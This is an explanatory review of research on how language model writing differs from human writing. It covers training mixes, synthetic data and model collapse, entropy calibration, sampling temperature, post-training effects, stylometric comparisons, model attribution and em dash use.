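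Models are trained on very different mixes of text, so there is no single "average of the training data" that they could all share. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that over 95% of the previous model's text came from the web. GPT-3's developers gave two collections of books 16% of the weight in its training mix, according to Dodge and colleagues, while OLMo 3's list of sources has no separate entry for novels or other published books.

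Changing how heavily each source is weighted has a limited effect on style, because a model learns what people write in each context. In the earlier example, academic articles use "delve into" 20% of the time and forum posts never do. If the academic share of the corpus rises from a half to three-quarters, a perfect model still never uses the phrase in a recognisable forum post. The phrase becomes more common only when the prompt doesn't indicate the source, rising from 10% to 15%.

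A filter that selects within a genre distorts style more than one that changes the mix of genres. Suppose 30% of forum posts contain "gonna" and a filter deletes half of these but no other posts. The share among the remaining posts is 15 out of 85, or about 18%. A model that fit the remaining posts perfectly would use "gonna" too rarely even when the prompt clearly called for a forum post, and no prompt could recover the original frequency. Quality scorers are therefore more worrying for the style of ordinary writing than the extra code and mathematics.

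### Text that no person wrote

Some of the training text is machine-generated, and this was already true before chatbots. Google's patent archive contributed more text to C4 than any other website. Dodge and colleagues found that more than a tenth of the patents there came from offices that require a language other than English, and Google translates such patents by machine. OLMo 3's snapshots also cover the two years after ChatGPT's release, when people were publishing more and more AI-written pages.

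Developers also add machine-written text on purpose. In the intermediate stage of OLMo 3's base-model training, about 57.5% of the 100 billion tokens come from sources the developers label synthetic. These include mathematics problems, Python programs, worked reasoning, and questions and answers made from Reddit posts and Wikipedia articles. The synthetic text equals only about 1% of the amount of text in the main stage, but the model is trained on it later. Developers include it to improve particular skills, not to represent human prose.

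If models train on the output of earlier models, rare kinds of text can disappear. Imagine a chain of programs that learn only sentence length. Each one measures the mean and variance of $n$ texts by the program before it, then writes new texts from a bell curve with those values. The variance of a sample around its own mean is, on average, slightly smaller than the true variance, so after $g$ generations the expected variance is

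$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_g^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{g}\sigma_0^2$$

With 100 texts per generation, an average of 37% of the original variance remains after 100 generations. Rare phrases are easier to lose. If a phrase is missing by chance from one generation's output, later programs that copy frequencies can never bring it back.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on text from Wikipedia, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. The models first lost the rare parts of the original distribution, and later their text degenerated. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every round.

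Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't throw away the old text each time. They compared replacing the data in every generation with adding each generation's output to everything before it. In a simple case, fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, the first generation's error is multiplied by at most

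$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{16} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

however long the chain becomes. Their experiments with small language models gave the same picture. (The "real" text in those experiments was a set of children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, so they tested whether keeping the original data helps, and not whether the original data must be human.)

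OLMo 3's recipe is much closer to accumulation. It keeps trillions of tokens from years of old snapshots and adds comparatively little synthetic text. As long as developers keep doing this, there is little reason to expect the runaway collapse that Shumailov and colleagues produced.

Even if a model avoids collapse, machine-written text in its corpus can shift word frequencies away from those in human writing. Suppose people use a word once per 10,000 words, machines use it ten times per 10,000, and a fifth of the corpus is machine-written. The word's frequency in the corpus is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 per 10,000, and a model that matches the corpus will use it nearly three times as often as people do. Quality scorers could increase the machine-written share. An assistant model wrote the rewrites that scored so well with Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's educational scorers, so the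 experiment can't separate a preference for Wikipedia's style from a preference for the assistant's.

### Inherited bias and added bias

A model's style can differ from human writing because its corpus does, or because training has moved the model away from the corpus. For any feature that one can count, let $h$ be its frequency in some kind of human writing, $c$ its frequency in the same kind of text in the corpus, and $m$ its frequency in the model's output. Then

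$$\frac{m}{h} = \frac{c}{h} \times \frac{m}{c}$$

The first factor on the right is the bias the model inherits, and the second is what training and generation add. If a word appears 10 times per million words in human writing, 20 times in the corpus and 300 times in the model's output (all invented figures), the model overuses it by a factor of 30. The corpus accounts for a factor of 2, and training and generation account for a factor of 15.

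This is difficult to work out for a real model because researchers can count $c$ only in open corpora, and for most kinds of writing there is no good sample of what people produce outside the web. Studies of closed models therefore usually compare $m$ with $h$ and can't show where the difference arose.

The largest study of whose writing the models resemble, *Large language models, social demography, and hegemony* (Alvero, Lee and colleagues, 2024), has this limitation. It compared over 150,000 US college admissions essays with about 26,000 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in answer to the same questions. The human essays came from 35,789 Latino applicants to the University of California and 10,619 applicants to a private university's engineering school, all of whom applied before ChatGPT's release. The study measured 76 features of each text, such as the share of long words, verbs or articles.

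The researchers picked out the features that differed most between groups of applicants, then checked which group's essays the generated essays were closer to. On features that separated applicants by their parents' education, the generated essays were closer to those of applicants with a college-educated parent 76% to 81% of the time. On features that separated applicants from richer and poorer social surroundings, measured by how many friendships in a postcode cross class lines, they were closer to the better-off group's essays 80% to 92% of the time. On features that separated men from women, they were closer to the men's essays 66% to 79% of the time.

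A second test used all the features together to find the human essay most similar to each generated one. At the private university, 80% of applicants had a college-educated parent, but these applicants wrote 93% to 96% of the closest matches. For public university applicants, the difference was almost zero with GPT-4 and only three points higher among the matches with GPT-3.5. The result for gender depended on the model. Women made up 62% of the public university applicants, but wrote 72% of the closest matches for GPT-3.5 and 45% of those for GPT-4. The link with social advantage is therefore better supported than the one with gender.

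Even the link with advantage needs careful interpretation, because the generated essays did not closely resemble those of any group. Alvero and colleagues found that machine and human essays differed more than groups of applicants differed from each other. The generated essays also varied less than the human ones, even at a temperature of 1.2, which should make output more varied. They used more long words than people did, and earlier research had linked long words to higher test scores. If a model writes much more formally than every group, its essays will be closest to those of the most formal group, even if it did not copy that group.

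In the study, about 20% of University of California applicants used some Spanish in their essays, and none of the generated essays did. This difference could well be inherited from the training text, because language classifiers designed for one language per page would tend to remove mixed text from a corpus. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also went through post-training, which could equally have taught them to answer English requests only in English. Essays from their base models would help to decide between the two explanations.

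## Do base models write like people?

A base model's writing shows what next-token prediction produces before anyone trains the model to answer requests or please raters. Low log loss means that the model predicts a person's next token well when a person also wrote all the preceding text. But when the model writes, it continues its own text, which it can do less well.

### Entropy calibration

Cao and colleagues test for this by comparing two averages. One is the model's log loss on human text. The other is the entropy of the model's own text, which comes from applying the same calculation to text drawn from the model. If $p$ stands for human writing and $q$ for the model, the model is entropy calibrated when

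$$\underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\,\ln q(y)}_{\text{entropy of the model's own text}} = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\,\ln q(y)}_{\text{log loss on human text}}$$

Both sides use the model's probabilities and differ only in the texts. Researchers can therefore run the test with samples of human and generated text, without knowing any true probabilities.

In the example where writers choose "look at", "examine" and "delve into" 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the matching model's entropy and log loss are both 0.898 nats. The sharpened model, which writes "look at" 80% of the time, has an entropy of 0.613 and a log loss of 1.003. A model that converges on typical phrases will likewise have a higher log loss than entropy. A model that used the phrases 50%, 30% and 20% of the time would have the opposite gap, with an entropy of 1.030 and a log loss of 0.938, because its choices are too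 random. A gap in either direction proves that a model doesn't match the writers, but a model can also fail to match them without a gap, as the uniform model does with 1.099 for both.

### Small errors add up

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced this comparison and found that the models of the time wrote too randomly. It reported perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the log loss and can be read as the number of equally likely next tokens. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a perplexity of 23.7 on New York Times articles and 61.2 by the 700th token of its own text. Perplexity also rose for three other models, though in the mildest case only from 28.1 to 34.7.

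The rise comes from errors building up. An odd token leaves the model in a context unlike its training text, so the next token is more likely to be odd too.

Braverman and colleagues also worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a model's divergence from human text is at most $\varepsilon$ nats per token, its list has $M$ tokens, and it writes texts of length $T$. (The proof also mixes in a tiny share of random text, so that no probability is zero.) The gap between log loss and entropy per token is then at most

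$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\ln M + \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right)$$

The bound comes from applying Pinsker's inequality to whole texts, and it grows with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the entropy per token can't exceed $\ln 50{,}000$, or 10.8 nats. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound passes that maximum at about 50 tokens, so it is useless for anything longer than a short paragraph.

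The proof illustrates how this could happen with a model that is perfect except for a 1 in 1,000 chance, at every step, of switching permanently to random tokens. This flaw raises the model's loss on human text by only about 0.001 nats per token, because its probability for each real continuation is at most a thousandth too low. But 63% of the 1,000-token texts it writes turn into gibberish before the end, and more than a third of all its tokens are random.

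### Nineteen base models

Real models may not be as bad as the worst case, so Cao and colleagues measured the gap in 19 base models from four open families (Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5). The models ranged from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. They continued Wikipedia articles, stories from a Reddit writing forum, and solutions to programming-contest problems. Each continuation began after 128 tokens of human text and ran to at most 1,024 tokens. There were 5,000 examples of each kind of text.

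Log loss on the human originals stayed level or fell slightly from the start of a text to its end. The entropy of the generated text was much higher and kept rising. For the articles and stories, it rose about as fast in large models as in small ones.

Text sampled from these models is harder to predict than human text, whereas we would expect it to be easier to predict if next-token prediction made models converge on the average.

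Base models' additional randomness doesn't mean they have a wider range of good styles than people. Cao and colleagues sorted excerpts of Qwen2.5 14B's Wikipedia continuations by entropy and printed some from each level. Those below 1 nat per token, such as a long list of tropical storms, were repetitive or copied from the training text. Those around 2.5 nats read like ordinary articles. Those at about 5 nats were incoherent, and one mentions "Kiwi tossed with autoimmune syrups". An automatic comparison with human text also gave lower scores to excerpts with very low or very high entropy.

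### Why more data helps so little

Cao and colleagues found that increasing model size barely narrowed this gap for prose. They fitted a curve in which the gap is proportional to model size raised to some exponent, and the exponents for prose were close to zero. An exponent of −1 would mean that a tenfold increase in size cuts the gap to a tenth, while 0 would mean that size has no effect. If the exponent is −0.10 and data grow in proportion to model size, cutting the gap to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data.

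Their explanation is that there are always more rare words. In many collections of text, the frequency of the $i$-th most common word is roughly proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, as it is for prose, rare words together make up a large share of the text. Code has a higher $\alpha$ because it reuses common tokens more.

Cao and colleagues then consider a very simple program that has counted $m$ tokens of training text:

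1. The program draws tokens at the frequencies it has counted.
2. If it draws a token that occurred only once in training, it derails and draws from a much more random distribution from then on.
3. Let $r$ be the chance of such a draw at each step. The chance of having derailed by step $t$ is $1-(1-r)^t$, which is about $rt$ when $r$ is small. Average entropy therefore rises in a straight line with length.
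4. For large $m$, $r$ is proportional to $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$.

A thousand times more data makes derailing ten times rarer if $\alpha = 1.5$, but only about halves its rate if $\alpha = 1.1$, because in that case the additional data bring in many new words that also occur just once.

| Text | $\alpha$ | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
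| Reddit stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Contest code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Code does improve faster than prose, as predicted, but three kinds of text are too few to establish the rule. The formula also applies only when $\alpha$ is above 1, so the positive figure for Wikipedia isn't evidence that more data makes models worse. Real models also do more than count tokens. Cao and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning applies to rare ideas and facts, but they did not test this.

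The newer families do somewhat better on prose. With an exponent of −0.13, a tenfold reduction would take about 50 million times as much data, which is still far out of reach. Cao and colleagues speculate that the newer families improved because base-model training now includes a late stage on better but less varied text. In OLMo 3, that stage includes some instructions and answers, so if this explanation is right, newer base models may write more steadily partly because they are already a little like assistants.

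### Temperature and truncation

Larger models still produce readable pages because operators usually adjust the probabilities before drawing tokens. Without this adjustment, the small probabilities a model assigns to unsuitable tokens add up. If 40,000 tokens that make no sense in context each have a probability of one in a million, the model draws one of them about once every 25 tokens.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* calls this the "unreliable tail" and proposes cutting it off. Its method, nucleus or top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share $p$, such as 95%. It then scales those probabilities up to add to 1 and draws from the set. An older method, top-k sampling, always keeps the same number of tokens, which works badly because the number of reasonable next words can vary from one to hundreds.

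The paper tested these methods on 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens from GPT-2 Large. The human originals had a perplexity of 12.4, and text drawn from the unadjusted probabilities had 22.7. Nucleus sampling with $p = 0.95$ came close to the human figure at 13.1, while keeping only the top 40 tokens gave a much lower 6.9. Always taking the most probable token gave 1.5, and 74% of those passages ended in a loop, compared with 0.3% of the human ones. Loops are hard to escape because each repetition of a phrase makes another one more probable. The paper suggests that people avoid very predictable text because they try not to state the obvious, but this is a conjecture, and results from larger models don't settle it.

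*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why truncation works. If there is a limit to how much a model overestimates any token's probability, then people must sometimes use every token that the model rates above some threshold. Cutting everything below the threshold therefore removes all the nonsense, but it also removes rare tokens that people do use.

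Lowering the temperature $\tau$ is another way to avoid the tail. It raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales:

$$q_\tau(x) = \frac{q(x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{x'} q(x')^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring each probability. The squares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. These add up to 0.46, and dividing each by that total gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. Here is how different settings affect a model that matches the writers perfectly.

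| Setting | "look at" | "examine" | "delve into" | Entropy (nats) | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.898 | 0.898 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 65% | 28% | 7% | 0.818 | 0.907 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 0.594 | 1.019 |
| Nucleus, $p$ = 0.9 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0.637 | infinite |

Lowering the sampling temperature is one source of drift towards typical wording, and it comes from the operator's setting rather than from the model. The setting affects every choice in a text, so the differences multiply. If a text contains ten choices between "look at" and less likely alternatives, the chance that all ten are "look at" is 0.6% at a temperature of 1 and 8.6% at 0.5.

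Lowering the temperature slightly can bring the entropy of a base model that writes too randomly down to the right level. Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8 and found that the best setting was similar for models of different sizes. But log loss rose each time, so the adjusted models covered human writing less well. A lower temperature can make the total variety look human while replacing some of people's rarer choices with common ones.

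Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off can be avoided. Adjusting each token's probability according to how unpredictable the text after it would be could calibrate entropy without raising log loss. A rare word that leads to a sensible sentence could then stay, while one that leads to gibberish would become less likely. Their procedure is impractical because it requires a separate predictor for every position and every possible token. Ahmed and Singh made the idea usable by looking only a few tokens ahead and checking only the most promising candidates. In their tests on creative writing, an automatic judge preferred the results to those of top-p and top-k sampling, and the texts were more varied.

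### The effect of post-training on entropy

Post-training changes the two averages in much the same way as lowering the temperature. Cao and colleagues compared base models with their assistant versions and found that the assistants generally had lower entropy on their own text and higher log loss on human text. In the Qwen2.5 family, the change was greater in larger models, and the largest assistants had too little entropy. Llama 3 was an exception, as the gap between its two averages seemed to grow after post-training. Cao and colleagues suspect that their software split text into tokens incorrectly for those models.

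*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found a similar pattern in fiction. In 18 to 20 of 22 comparisons, post-training significantly widened the gap in unpredictability between human text and the model's own continuation. Llama 3.1 8B was one of two exceptions, so a software fault may not fully explain the odd result for Llama 3. The base models in this study already wrote more predictably than the human authors, which seems to contradict Cao and colleagues. Different sampling settings or more surprising human texts could explain the discrepancy. With GPT-2 Large, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 took perplexity from well above the human figure to below it.

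In conversation, base models seem to come closer to the predictability of human writing. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that base models had nearly the same perplexity on human dialogue as on their own. The assistant versions had very low perplexity on their own replies and much higher perplexity on people's. Conversational turns are usually short, so errors probably build up less than in a 1,000-token article.

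### Continuing the same openings

Entropy measures how predictable a text is, but two equally predictable texts can have very different styles. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared style more directly by having base models and assistants continue the same human-written openings. They used 100 openings from each of five genres, along with the human author's own continuation of each. They tested eight assistants with 3 to 14 billion parameters and the base models behind them. All ran at a temperature of 1 with nucleus sampling at 0.95, so the sampling settings can't explain a difference between base models and assistants. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human one.

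Their first measure was overlap with a very large collection of text, nearly all from before 2023. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in the collection, then averaged the lengths of these runs.

| Genre | Human | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| News articles | 11.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 |
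| College essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Short stories | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

In every genre, the base models are closer to the human texts than the assistants are. But the human figures are probably too high, because the collection includes some of the sources the human texts came from, and a text that matches itself gets a very long run. This problem is smallest for the opinion pieces, where the human authors are only 1.0 word ahead of the base models, compared with 3.4 to 5.0 words in the other genres. Memorisation could also raise the base models' scores, since a model that continues a known article word for word would get a high overlap without writing more like a person.

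*LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) compared passages from SmolLM2, a family of small open models, with existing text by meaning rather than exact wording. When the models continued human text, their passages were about as novel as human writing. Post-training made the models' output more novel, which agrees with the lower overlap that Anand and colleagues found. "Novel" here only means further from existing text, so it can describe an uncommon style as well as an original idea.

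The second measure was how often AI-text detectors flagged the continuations as machine-written. Pangram, the most accurate of the seven detectors, flagged 9.2% of the base models' texts and 98.5% of the assistants' texts. GPTZero flagged 2.9% and 84.5%. Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that didn't flag the assistants more often, and it also wrongly flagged more human text.

These figures are strong evidence that the recognisable "AI style" isn't inherent to language models, but much weaker evidence that base models write like people. Detectors are trained largely on assistants' text, so they could miss a base model's writing even if it had oddities of its own. Anand and colleagues also removed faulty base-model outputs and used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to help select sound ones. This filtering would have removed incoherent texts like those Cao and colleagues found, which no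 reader would mistake for ordinary human prose.

The prompts differed too. A base model received the opening as plain text, while an assistant received a request (for example, to write a news article on a given subject) and was told to begin with the same opening. To check how much this mattered, Anand and colleagues gave three of the assistants the same plain text as their base models. The assistants' detection rates were still higher than the base models', by 31 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B, 51 for Llama 3.1 8B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B. Part of the assistant style therefore depends on receiving a request, but much of it appears even when the model is only continuing a text.

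## How does the writing of chat assistants differ from human writing?

Detectors flag most of what assistants write, but a flag doesn't show which features of style triggered it. To find those features, linguists compare how often particular words and grammatical constructions appear in human and machine text.

### Grammar and vocabulary

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, started with 12,000 English texts from academic writing, news, fiction, blogs, speech, and film and television scripts. From each text they took two consecutive passages of about 500 words. They gave six models the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the results with the author's second passage. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and assistant versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B.

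In each passage they measured 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to describe how English varies between situations such as conversation and academic writing. Here are five of them, with made-up examples.

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "*Smiling at the guard*, she walked in" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "*That he left* surprised nobody" | 2.6 times |
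| Nominalisation (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination | "*noise and dust*" | 1.9 times |
| Agentless passive | "the window *was broken*" | about half |

GPT-4o wrote this sentence about a wrestling match, with two participial clauses shown in italics: "Bryan, *leaning on his agility*, dances around the ring, *evading Show's heavy blows*." It also has a nominalisation, "agility", from "agile". Without participial clauses, it could read "Bryan relies on his agility. He dances around the ring and evades Show's heavy blows."

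All four assistants used participial clauses at 2 to 5 times the human rate and nominalisations at 1.5 to 2 times. The Llama base models used participial clauses, nominalisations and agentless passives at rates much closer to those in human writing. Since a base model and its assistant version share their pretraining, the choice of web text can't explain the gap between them. Larger models were no closer to human writing than smaller ones.

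Some of these differences in average rates are large. For participial clauses, the average difference in rate between GPT-4o's passage and the human author's was 1.38 times the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences followed a bell curve, GPT-4o's passage would have the higher rate in about 92% of pairs. Average rates don't show whether the assistants' passages also varied less than the human ones.

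The assistants' vocabulary also differed from that of human writers. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its passages. Such words are unremarkable in a novel, but the assistants also used them in academic articles and news. The base models overused different words, mostly names. Llama 3 8B overused "Deborah" largely because one of its passages repeated the name 308 times, in the kind of loop that base models fall into.

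Reinhart and colleagues also trained a program to identify the source of a passage using only the 66 features. With seven possible sources, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. It labeled only 4.2% of machine passages as human, and most of its errors were between two sizes of the same model. A simpler program, which adds up the evidence from each feature separately, could tell even the base models' passages from human ones about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

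The programs did much worse on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, so a list of distinguishing features drawn from one model and set of genres may not apply to others.

### Are the human texts comparable?

A difference in style could come from comparing different kinds of text, since a press release has more nominalisations than a chat between friends, whoever writes it. Reinhart and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by comparing human and assistant continuations of the same document. Some mismatch may remain, because the human passage comes from the middle of a longer work, while an assistant may try to bring its 500 words to a conclusion. That might explain some of the grand vocabulary, but it is hard to see why it would make participial clauses five times as common.

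Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, controlled for genre in another way, by comparing seven open assistants with people separately in five kinds of English: recorded conversations, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, stories from a Reddit forum and BBC news. Each prompt described the circumstances of one real text, such as the speakers and topic of a conversation, instead of giving an opening to continue. All the human texts predated ChatGPT's release.

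To compare whole sets of texts on 67 of Biber's features at once, they used a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are human texts and $y$ and $y'$ are generated ones. The score $k$ is 1 for two texts with identical features and falls towards 0 as they diverge. The distance is large when texts resemble others in their own group more than those in the other group. It is zero only if both groups have the same distribution of features, so a shift in the mean or a loss of spread will raise it.

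Two samples of 600 human texts of the same kind were rarely more than about 0.0025 apart. In every kind of text, every model's writing was further than that from human writing. Including up to three human examples in the prompt usually reduced the distance only a little, and never enough to reach the human range.

Nieth and colleagues found both a shift in the average frequency of linguistic features and a loss of spread, but the shift was more consistent. Every model used participial clauses and nominalisations more often than humans did in every genre, except for the Qwen models in stories. The total variance of the features was generally lower than in human text in four of the five genres, but higher in conversation.

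Texts in the same genre can still have different purposes. The people in the recordings were talking to each other, while the models were inventing a transcript. The models also differed most from people in conversation, relative to the human baseline. Dialogue by human screenwriters might be a fairer comparison for that part of the study.

*Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) compared generated statistics reports with expert writing and with student reports that predate these models. Experts wrote more densely than students, who used more contractions and words like "I" and "we". The generated reports were denser than both, whereas an average of the two groups would fall between them.

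### How widely do the texts scatter?

O'Sullivan (2025), in *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing*, examined both the position and the spread of short stories in style, using Burrows' Delta, a measure that literary scholars use to work out who wrote a disputed text. It compares how often texts use the 100 most frequent words in a collection. These are mostly words such as "the", "and" and "of", whose frequency depends little on the subject.

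1. For each word, find its frequency in every text, then the mean and standard deviation of those frequencies.
2. Convert each text's frequency to a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations above or below the mean.
3. For two texts $A$ and $B$, average the absolute differences between their z-scores:

$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|z_i(A) - z_i(B)\right|$$

Suppose "the" makes up 5% of the words in an average text, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A text with 6% has a z-score of 1 and a text with 4.5% has a z-score of −0.5. The two scores differ by 1.5, and that difference is the value for this word that goes into the average.

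The collection held 250 stories by paid online workers, 80 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 50 by Llama 3 70B. People and models responded to the same two prompts, in which someone creates an artificial human and either the creator or another person falls in love with it. The human stories varied widely, while each model's stories clustered tightly, GPT-4's more so than GPT-3.5's. The models' stories also differed from the human stories on average. Their clusters lay near one another and mostly apart from the human stories, although a few GPT-3.5 stories fell among the human ones.

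The comparison is between 250 people and a handful of programs, and many stories by one person might also cluster. That is still the right comparison for a model that is supposed to reproduce the range of human writing, because such a model would write like a different person each time. Length is a more serious problem, because the prompt asked for 150 to 500 words, and chance has a large effect on how often even "the" appears in a text that short. If the human stories were shorter than the models', chance alone would make them vary more.

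In *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts*, Zanotto and Aroyehun (2025) compared how much human and machine texts vary, using a much larger collection that covered eleven older models and eight genres. The results were mixed. Human texts varied more than machine texts on ten countable features, such as sentence length and the depth of the grammar, but chat models' texts varied about as much as human texts when a neural network represented their style as numbers. Both results are hard to interpret because Zanotto and Aroyehun measured each text's distance from the centre of its group, then took the standard deviation of those distances. A group whose texts were all equally far from the centre would score zero, even if that distance was large.

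Results also depend on whether one measures variety within a text or between texts. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared text by eight assistants with human text in five genres. On average, the machine texts had a more varied vocabulary, by two standard deviations of the human texts, and more even word frequencies, by one standard deviation. Machine texts could still vary less from one another, because a hundred essays can each use many different words and all use the same ones. Using 14 simple features, Shan and colleagues could distinguish most models' texts from human ones with over 90% accuracy, but the accuracy was only 79% for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI.

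### Telling models apart

Chat assistants differ in style from one another, which they would not if they had all settled on the average of the same text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a neural network on 10,000 answers from each. The network correctly identified which model had written a new answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

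They then removed parts of the answers and trained new classifiers on what was left.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy with five models |
|---|---|
| Full answers | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting, such as headings, bold type and lists | 73.1% |
| Answers that another model had paraphrased | 91.4% |
| Answers that another model had translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
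| One-paragraph summaries by another model | 58.1% |

Most answers can be traced to the model that wrote them by word choice alone. ChatGPT tended to use "certainly" and "such as", for example, and Claude "according to" and "based on". But the answers could still be traced after paraphrasing and translation, so the models must also differ in what they include and how they arrange it.

Accuracy can be high even when the differences are small. If 100 independent clues each favor the right one of two models 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. Sun and colleagues tested no human texts, so their result shows that the models' styles differ from one another, but not how any of them differs from human writing in mean or spread.

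Nor does it rule out that each model matches its own training text, since developers use different mixtures. Four base models were already distinguishable, with an accuracy of 87.3% where guessing gives 25%. Their assistant versions reached 96.3%. Formatting alone identified the assistants 77.7% of the time but the base models only 38.5%, so formatting habits seem to come mostly from post-training. (The base models had different prompts, taken from web pages, which may account for part of the gap.)

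Much of a model's recognisable style can come from the example answers used in post-training. When Sun and colleagues trained two base models from different developers on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy in telling the models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, the linguist Rudnicka compared short texts about diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini using Burrows' Delta, a measure of stylistic distance. A sample of ChatGPT's texts was 0.92 from the full set of ChatGPT texts and 1.49 from Gemini's. The first figure is slightly lower than it would otherwise be because the full ChatGPT set included the sample. ChatGPT wrote "glucose" more than twice as often as "sugar", and Gemini did the reverse. Both words are common in writing about diabetes, so if both models wrote like the same average,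 they would have used the two words in the same ratio.

Newer models are just as recognisable, at least when they come from the largest developers. For *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. They then asked other models who had written each one, with no list of candidates or special training. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the other eight companies, the best result was 35%.

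All three wrongly attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, to Claude. Anthropic has accused the developers of both of training on Claude's output, which would fit the earlier experiment with ChatGPT dialogues. Desai and colleagues found several of Claude's habits in these texts and far fewer in those by earlier Kimi and GLM models, which suggests that the errors weren't just a failure to recognise newer models.

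### The em dash

The em dash, the long dash that sets off part of a sentence, is probably the best-known supposed sign of AI writing. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve assistants for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. In a second round, Freeburg also told them to write flowing prose with no headings, bold type, bullet points or lists. Some of the em dash rates are below.

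| Source | Em dashes per 1,000 words | With formatting forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |
| Eight human essays | 3.2 (range 0.3 to 17.1) | not applicable |

Some models used more em dashes than the human average and others used fewer. GPT-4.1 used just over three times as many, while Llama used none. The average for all twelve models was 4.7, fairly close to the human figure, although several models were far from it. One human author used more than any of the models. Freeburg doesn't compare the variation between one model's essays with the variation between people's, so the figures don't show whether a model's writing is less varied.

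The human average also depends heavily on genre. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) counted dashes in 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction. Up to 2025, the papers had between 0.7 and 1.4 dashes per 1,000 tokens, counting em dashes, shorter dashes and double hyphens together. Compared with these papers, even GPT-4o used a lot of dashes. Counts of the em dash character alone were unreliable, and fell to zero in some years because of how the papers were scanned.

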